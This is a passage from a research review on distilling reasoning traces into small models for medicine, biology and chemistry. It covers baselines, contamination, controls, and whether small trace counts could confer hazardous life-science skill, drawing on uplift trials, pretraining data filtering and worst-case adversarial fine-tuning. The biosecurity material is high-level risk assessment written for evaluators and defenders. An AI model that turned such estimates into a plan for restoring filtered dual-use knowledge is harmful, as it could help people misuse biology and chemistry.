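This is the clearest evidence for activation in any of these projects. But it comes from 462,000 traces, so it doesn't show how few would have the same effect. Activation also didn't help Qwen on LabBench, where the mathematics traces lowered the score by 2.2 points and the science traces by 0.6.

### Style, votes and false starts

Some results fit the format account better. In the medical audit, training raised the average share of correct answers among the 64 samples by 4.7 points, from 71.4% to 76.2%, but raised the majority-vote score by 9.7 points. About half of the majority-vote gain therefore came from a change in how the answers were spread. Voting works well when a model's wrong answers vary rather than repeat, and the student's seem to have varied more after training.

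Jiang and colleagues found that the student also settled on an answer later than the base model did. They cut off each trace at various points and measured which option the model favoured. Before any reasoning, the base model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the student. If the student were choosing an answer first and then writing an explanation that had no effect on it, its probability should have been higher than the base model's. The student's false steps may be part of a real search that reaches the correct answer more often.

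Other work also suggests that the structure of a reasoning trace matters more than whether its details are correct. The company Snorkel AI describes research that found this for long traces, and in which 17,000 examples were enough to distill reasoning into smaller models. Consistent with this, the s1 student improved even though many of its traces were wrong. But structure alone can't explain why the m1 traces helped Llama so much more than the HuatuoGPT-o1 traces did, since both sets contain backtracking and self-correction.

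Training on reasoning traces can also make a student easier to mislead. Thapa and colleagues started each model's reply with a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer and let the model continue. Accuracy fell from 44.4% to 29.3% for Llama without trace training, and from 50.4% to 24.4% for the student trained on MedReason's traces. That student adopted the suggested answer in 86% of its failures. The accuracy of the student trained on m1's traces fell from 56.1% to 45.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than four points.

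To fix this, the group added similar false starts to a quarter of the m1 traces, each followed by the original reasoning. With misleading openings, the Llama student then lost 4.9% of its score, down from 19.3%, and its ordinary accuracy rose slightly. The false starts contained no new medical knowledge, so they must have taught the student how to respond to a doubtful suggestion.

Long reasoning does not always help in medicine, even for strong models. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) covers 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as the long, fragmented notes in patient records. Asking for written reasoning consistently lowered the scores of 86.3% of the models, and the weaker models lost the most. A small student that learns to write long traces from exam questions may therefore get worse at reading patient records, and its exam scores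 would not show this.

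## How far the projects can be compared

Different groups measured their models with different prompts and marking programs, so it is hard to tell whether 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 did more for a student model than 20,000 from GPT-4o. Even before distillation, the same model's score varies from paper to paper, sometimes by more than distillation added.

### One untrained model, several scores

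The m1 student, built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 71.0% on MedQA after training on 1,000 traces. Its gain over the base model is 14.0, 9.5 or 6.5 points, depending on the baseline. Chen and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 57.0%, and Huang and colleagues measured it at 61.5%, or 64.5% when they prompted it to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues also list 57.0%, but they probably copied it from Chen, because their scores for the model on MedMCQA and PubMedQA also match Chen's to the decimal.

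Baseline scores for Llama-3.1-8B vary even more. Chen and colleagues started from a MedQA score of 58.7% and reached 69.0% after training the model on 20,000 traces. Llama without that training scored 67.5% in a September 2026 test where models reasoned before answering, and 66.8% on 500 of the same questions in the audit of reasoning steps by Jiang, Peng and colleagues. Comparisons between laboratories are rough, but a better prompt alone might have produced most of the 10.3-point gain.

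Scores for the same trained model also differ between sources. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scores 72.6% on MedQA in its own paper, 74.8% in the m1 paper and 77.9% in the model card for BrainMed-8B, a 2026 model that BrainHealthAI made by training HuatuoGPT-o1-8B further. BrainHealthAI's marking program accepts the text of an option, or a near match, when it finds no answer letter, which probably explains some of the difference. Wu and colleagues had earlier trained HuatuoGPT-o1-8B further on the MedReason traces, which raised its average over six tests by 1.4 points. When BrainHealthAI trained it on 44,351 examples that included MedReason data, its average on the same six tests fell by about as much.

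### Test questions in the original training

Contamination makes a gain look larger than it is if the traces cover test questions, because only the score after distillation rises. If the base model saw test questions in its original training, its scores before and after distillation are both too high, and much of the error cancels out.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for signs that fourteen current models had memorised medical tests, using 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and Medbullets. The models answered the questions in the usual format, answered them again without the options, and then tried to write each question from its options alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal left PubMedQA out of the last two tasks because its options are always yes, no and maybe. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the free-text answers and the rebuilt questions.

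The two best models rebuilt 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions from the options alone, and the weakest rebuilt 9.3%. More accurate models rebuilt more questions (correlation 0.87). On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the others. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would easy questions with distinctive options, which are simpler both to answer and to rebuild.

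Further checks favour the second explanation.

- Two raters, both copies of Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 of the accepted reconstructions. They judged that 107 could be inferred from the options, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak, because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details.
- The models received the first half of 180 questions and had to complete them. Naming the source dataset should help a model that has memorised it, but the overlap with the real text was the same with the name and without it (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale). Near-verbatim completions appeared in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without.
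- When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were no more likely to answer it correctly than those that couldn't, within the margin of error.

High scores are therefore unlikely to come from word-for-word memorisation, though the models may still have trained on paraphrases or discussions of the questions. Of the fourteen models, only Llama-3.1-8B was also a student in the distillation projects, and it was checked before distillation. Nobody has run these checks on the distilled students.

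Removing the answer options had a much larger effect, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. MedGemma 4B and 27B, which Google had specialised for medicine, lost the most. The distillation projects tested their medical student models mostly on multiple-choice questions, so part of what the models learned from the traces may be how to use the options.

### Test questions in the traces

Wu and colleagues state that they built MedReason only from the training portion of each dataset, to prevent leakage. But according to their appendix, they took 666 questions from MedXpertQA and 57 from Humanity's Last Exam for training and reserved the rest for testing. Even if no test question leaked, the student model had trained on questions from the same collections as two of its tests.

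BrainHealthAI reports that 30 of the 103 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 35 of the 308 from Medbullets overlapped with its training data, and it traces the overlap to MedReason. The evidence is a model card that doesn't explain how BrainHealthAI matched the questions, so the claim still needs to be checked against the MedReason data.

Even if the overlap is real, it can't explain most of MedReason's gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, 30 leaked questions could account for all ten of Mistral-7B's extra right answers, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only three. Without that test and the two versions of Medbullets, the average gain falls from 5.4 to 4.3 points for Llama and from 8.6 to 7.4 for Mistral. The MedVerse traces of Chen, Yang and colleagues also draw on MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam, so the same check would be useful there.

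Most projects filter their data. Chen and colleagues removed any training question that shared 64 consecutive characters with a test question, which catches copies but can miss reworded questions. Huang and colleagues' final check for duplicates and overlap with test data removed only 11 questions from m1, all from PubMedQA.

### Three controls

A claim about sample efficiency needs three comparisons, each of which rules out a different explanation for the gain.

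1. **Prompt the untrained student to reason.** Any improvement this brings needs no traces. The groups behind O1 Replication Journey and m1 both ran this control. On GPQA's medical questions, prompting raised Qwen2.5-7B from 42.6% to 52.6%, slightly more than training on 1,000 traces did (51.8%).
2. **Train the same student on the answers alone.** This shows how much the answer key contributes. HuatuoGPT-o1, OctoMed, LiteMedCoT-VL, SynthPert, PertReason, ether0 and the Wikipedia project all have this control. O1 Replication Journey, MedS3, MedReason, m1 and Resonance don't. Chen and colleagues' students scored 60.0% on MedQA after training on exam answers, 65.2% on GPT-4o's replies without traces and 69.0% on the full traces.
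3. **Test on questions from outside the training source.** This shows whether the student learned more than one exam's style. O1 Replication Journey, m1, OctoMed and the Wikipedia project did this in medicine, and SynthPert did it with an unseen cell line. Resonance trained and tested on reactions from the same patent collection.

A badly matched control can exaggerate the gain from traces, as in OctoMed and SynthPert, where the students trained on answers alone were unusually weak. The gain looks larger when training has damaged the student used for comparison.

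Outside tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training sources. Seven of m1's ten tests supplied no training questions. With 1,000 traces, the student gained 6.8 points on those seven and 5.8 on the other three. But two of the seven are versions of Medbullets, which prepares students for the same licensing exam that MedQA, one of the training sources, imitates. Without those two, the outside gain is 4.8 points with 1,000 traces and 5.9 with 23,493. The larger set raised scores on the three source tests by 8.3 points, so it helped most on the exams it came from.

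Thapa and colleagues later applied all three controls to the HuatuoGPT-o1, MedReason and m1 traces, and only training on the m1 traces clearly beat both prompting and training without traces.

### The projects side by side

Each row of the table gives a project's scores on its own tests, so the scores can be compared across a row but not down a column. The last column gives the closest available control and its score on the same tests. "n.r." means the project reports no clear figure. Scores are for models trained on traces only, before any reinforcement learning.

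| Project | Field | Student | Traces harvested | Traces kept | Answer visible to teacher | Untrained score | Trained score | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 Replication Journey | Medicine | Qwen2.5-32B | n.r. | 500 | n.r. | 64.2 (three exams) | 70.2 | Short reasoning: 67.1 |
| m1, small set | Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 37,816 | 1,000 | No | 51.3 (ten tests) | 57.8 | Prompted: 53.4 |
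| m1, full set | Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 37,816 | 23,493 | No | 51.3 (ten tests) | 60.3 | Prompted: 53.4 |
| MedVerse | Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | n.r. | 13,904 | Yes | 34.5 (five tests) | 39.3 | None |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | n.r. | 20,000 | Only told when wrong | 58.7 (MedQA) | 69.0 | Replies without traces: 65.2 |
| MedS3 | Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | n.r. | 24,441 | Key guided the search | 59.0 (eleven tests) | 62.7 | None |
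| MedReason | Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 45,725 | 32,682 | Yes | 45.8 (eight tests) | 51.2 | None |
| Wikipedia traces | Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | Over 533,000 | 34,293 | Yes | 53.6 (three tests, three languages) | 57.6 | Answers alone: 51.6 |
| LiteMedCoT-VL | Medicine, images | Qwen3-VL-2B | 152,601 | 152,601 | n.r. | 48.7 (PMC-VQA) | 64.9 | Answers and captions: 60.5 |
| ReasonMed | Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.75 million | 370,000 | During repairs | n.r. | 69.6 | Summaries alone: 67.0 |
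| OctoMed | Medicine | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | n.r. | 8.1 million | No | 48.1 (five text tests) | 67.8 | Answers alone, 100,000 examples: 29.2 |
| Label-free filtering | Biology | Qwen3-32B | About 432,000 | 4,800 | No | 27 (balanced accuracy) | 49 | Random traces: 32 |
| SynthPert | Biology | Distilled Llama 8B | n.r. | About 14,000 | Yes | 27 (balanced accuracy) | 55 | Outcomes alone: 40 |
| PertReason | Biology | Qwen3-4B | n.r. | About 126,000 | Yes | 36.4 (balanced accuracy) | 68.1 | Outcomes alone: 61.3 |
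| ether0, first stage | Chemistry | Mistral-Small, 24B | n.r. | 14,021 | No | n.r. | n.r. | Answers alone, for a later stage, as a chart |
| Resonance, 8B | Chemistry | Qwen3-8B | 40,000 | 40,000 | Yes | 1.2 (reaction products) | 31.0 | Eight examples in the prompt: 2.0 |
| Resonance, 27B | Chemistry | Qwen3.8-27B | 40,000 | 40,000 | Yes | 26.3 (reaction products) | 79.0 | None |

The table leaves out rBio, which used no teacher traces, and MiST, whose traces can't be separated from millions of ordinary chemistry examples. It also leaves out the study by Fesser and colleagues, which compared more than 100 student models instead of building one. The meaning of "kept" also varies between projects. For example, *MedPsy* (2026), a set of small medical models meant to run on users' own devices, lists 9,176 MedQA questions in its training data, but that is the number selected before a model wrote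 the answers.

Eight of the medical rows have a control, but in OctoMed and the Wikipedia project the control scored below the untrained student. In the other six rows, the student trained on traces beat the control by 2.6 to 6.9 points, and the lead did not grow steadily with the number of traces. It was 3.1 points with 500 traces, 6.9 with 23,493 and 2.6 with 370,000. These leads aren't directly comparable because the controls differed. ReasonMed's control had trained on short explanations of every question, while m1's had only a different prompt. A reader therefore can't rank the projects by dividing each one's gain by its trace count.

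The Resonance gains of 30 and 53 points are among the three largest in the table, but Aneesh and colleagues did not train either student on the reaction products alone. Much of each gain may therefore come from the recorded products, as most of PertReason's gain came from recorded outcomes.

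## What the trace counts can and cannot say about hazardous life-science skill

In m1, a thousand traces raised a small student model's medical score by 6.5 points. A risk assessor would have to make four assumptions to conclude from this that a thousand traces would also be enough to teach a hazardous skill.

1. Small trace sets raise scores in medicine, biology and chemistry.
2. Hazardous skill resembles the tasks in those tests.
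3. The student already holds most of the underlying knowledge, so the traces only have to bring it out.
4. Someone can obtain correct traces for the hazardous task and check them.

If all four hold, a few thousand traces would probably be enough. If one fails, the argument no longer supports that conclusion, but it could still be true for another reason. For example, a new enough student model might need no traces.

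### Small sets do raise scores

This premise is the best supported, but the headline gains in medicine shrink to a few points against the controls. In biology, the student model also received experimental results through the *SynthPert* traces.

It is harder to judge what a gain of a few exam points would mean for a hazardous task, because laboratory work is a chain of steps and an exam is a list of separate questions. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model's advice on each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.51 to 0.58, about what m1's first 1,000 traces did for its exam average, raises that chance from 0.1% to 0.4%. Raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.90 raises it from 11% to 35%. In real work, errors matter less because people can repeat a failed step, but a similar gain in score can be trivial for a weak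 student model and important for a strong one.

### Exam questions and laboratory work

The medical students answered written questions, which test only the lower levels of Miller's pyramid, whereas performing an experiment belongs at the top. A randomised trial offers the best evidence on the gap between written knowledge and practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model a dual-use workflow (one with both legitimate and harmful uses). About half had the internet but no language models, and the rest had the internet and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

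Models of that generation already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Yet only four of the 77 people with access to them (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that model access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In growing cells, they succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner.

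The gap between the models' test scores and the participants' results has two possible explanations. If the obstacle was hands-on skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, traces can do little to help because they are text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If the obstacle was bad advice, a better model would help, and so might a student model trained on its traces. The transcripts contain plenty of bad advice, and in one task the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

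Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined those transcripts for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They found that wrong advice was frequent, concluded that hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The 5.2% is therefore probably out of date as a measure of how much current models can help a novice, though better advice may not lead to more finished work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project, which removed some of the difficulty.

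Laboratory decisions are hard for current models even when no physical work is involved. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench* (not the multiple-choice test of the same name in the previous sections), took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. An AI agent sees what the scientists knew at the time and has to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents read earlier results well but rarely picked the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This is a company's preprint with one attempt per task, so the scores are rough. The effect of the hints supports the inference from small trace counts, because small trace sets seem to bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't use. But a hint also tells the agent which piece of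 evidence matters, and finding that evidence is much of the task.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also calls the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory work a significant constraint. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The tests may be part of the problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that benchmarks built on figures selected for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary work.

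Fesser and colleagues tested their student models on unfamiliar cases and found that gains don't carry over fully, even between written biology tasks. A student's gain on a harmless task will therefore tend to be larger than its gain on a hazardous one.

### Whether the student already has the knowledge

Small trace sets appear to work mainly by helping a student model use what it already knows, which probably explains why Aneesh and colleagues' two chemistry student models gained such different amounts from the same traces. The number of traces needed for hazardous skill should therefore depend heavily on how much of the relevant biology or chemistry the base model learned in pretraining.

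O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested what happens when that knowledge is missing. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered for dual-use biology. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the group removed all the flagged documents, 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier restored the harmless ones during the last phase of training. The full filter, including the classifier, used less than 1% as much computing as training.

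The group tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without being hazardous itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the group dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge did not drop.

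O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on scientific papers about the missing subjects, up to about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added protection only after pretraining. So a developer can make the third premise false. A student model without the facts has to get them from the traces, and since a trace about one problem seldom contains the fact that another problem needs, the number of traces required would rise steeply.

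However, this evidence concerns small, fairly weak models and multiple-choice recall. The group stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard test, and they describe their attempts to restore the knowledge as a lower bound on what others might manage. They also used papers rather than reasoning traces, which might teach faster or slower.

A model can also use knowledge it lacks if the prompt supplies it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, much as Li and colleagues' science students improved when given the relevant facts. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may offer little extra help in such cases, because a person who can find the passage can read it.

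### Obtaining and checking correct traces

Every project with large gains used an answer key that others had already produced. Examiners wrote the medical answers, laboratories produced the gene-activity results, and chemists recorded the reactions in patents. Hazardous tasks have no published exam, and for much practical work the only reliable check is the experiment itself.

The label-free biology project gives some idea of how much a student loses without an answer key. The student that Stoisser and colleagues trained on traces without experimental results scored 14 points lower in balanced accuracy than one trained with those results. Its task was to predict the outcome of one experiment, for which a teacher can at least make an informed guess. Laboratory judgement needs more than that. To mark 20 decisions, Reilly and colleagues needed private laboratory records, 20 to 22 criteria per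 decision, and biologists to check every task.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data may become a bigger obstacle than computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only harmless stand-ins. But O'Brien and colleagues also say that the relationship between the effort spent on such data and its effect on a model is poorly understood, so the cost can't be converted into a number of traces.

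Traces need to be correct when they cover facts that the student model lacks, because wrong ones would teach it wrong facts. The s1 student improved on a set with many wrong traces, but it had probably already learned most of the mathematics. The medical student model in the step-level audit gave more right answers while making more false steps, so a rising exam score might not reveal the damage, and a single false step could ruin laboratory work.

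### Direct tests by developers and governments

OpenAI measured the hazardous capability directly before releasing its open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, so the argument from harmless fields matters less. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the 120-billion-weight version further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to imitate a skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they did not release the resulting models.

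The biology model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and led by one point on that one. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the biology model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a DeepSeek-R1 model from May 2025. It was strong on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though its training included data aimed at that weakness. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in biology and chemistry.

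Wallace and colleagues relied mostly on reinforcement learning, so their study contains little about trace counts. In cybersecurity, they tried something close to distillation by training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful attempts. They saw no improvement, possibly because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively before its release. In biology, part of the rise in scores came from the model answering questions it had previously refused, so even a direct measurement can reflect greater willingness to answer rather than new skill.

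OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss. The model's biology scores were still about as high as those of o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents.

Wallace and colleagues plotted scores over the course of training, but they published no results for different amounts of data. They call their data "relatively small-scale" and say that they may have underestimated what the model could reach. Their negative result is still some evidence about quantity, because if a large effort leaves a model below a threshold, a smaller effort with the same methods probably would too. Had the model crossed the threshold, the study would not have shown how little data was enough. The study also covers only one student model, from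 2025.

The public assessments from 2026 add limited evidence on hazardous life-science skill, because much of the governments' work has been on cybersecurity. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the model used as the chemistry teacher for Resonance. Another AISI study of open models, published that month, also covers cyber skills. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included a test of expert reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, but the questions come from science olympiads and ordinary research.

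The closest match among developers is Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion weights. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled it from its larger Muse model. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. That rating applies to the finished model, so it does not show how the risk would change with more or fewer training examples.

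The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model could do after someone modifies it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously. No developer or government institute appears to have published a curve of biological or chemical risk against the amount of training data.

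### How public counts could mislead in either direction

Without such a curve, assessors have to adjust the public counts by judgement, and the known corrections pull in opposite directions.

| Feature of the public projects | Why a hazardous skill might need fewer traces | Why it might need more |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Most used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones start higher | A developer may have filtered the relevant knowledge out |
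| Teacher | 500 traces from o1 did more than 20,000 from GPT-4o | Even strong models often choose the wrong next experiment |
| Set size | Few groups looked for the smallest set that works | The count of kept traces hides the larger number harvested |
| Answer key | Some wrong traces do no harm if the student knows the subject | No key exists for many tasks, and experiments are slow |
| Test | Prompting or a better tool may supply part of the skill | Exams leave out practical skill |

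The student's base model is probably the largest source of underestimates. A larger or newer one can help as much as tens of thousands of traces, as the m1 and MedReason scores showed. Counts from early 2025 therefore go out of date with each new generation of open models, even if distillation methods do not improve.

The largest overestimate probably comes from treating the number of kept traces as all the work required. In m1 and s1, that number was a small fraction of what the teacher model generated. More data also does little to make up for a weak starting point. At the 0.6 points per doubling seen in two medical projects, a hundred times as many traces would add about four points, though at OctoMed's rate they would add about 17.

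The net effect of these errors depends on the skill. For written knowledge that a current open model mostly has, the published counts are more likely to be too high than too low. For troubleshooting and practical work, nobody has shown that traces transfer much skill, so a small count from an exam is no reason to expect that a small number would be enough.
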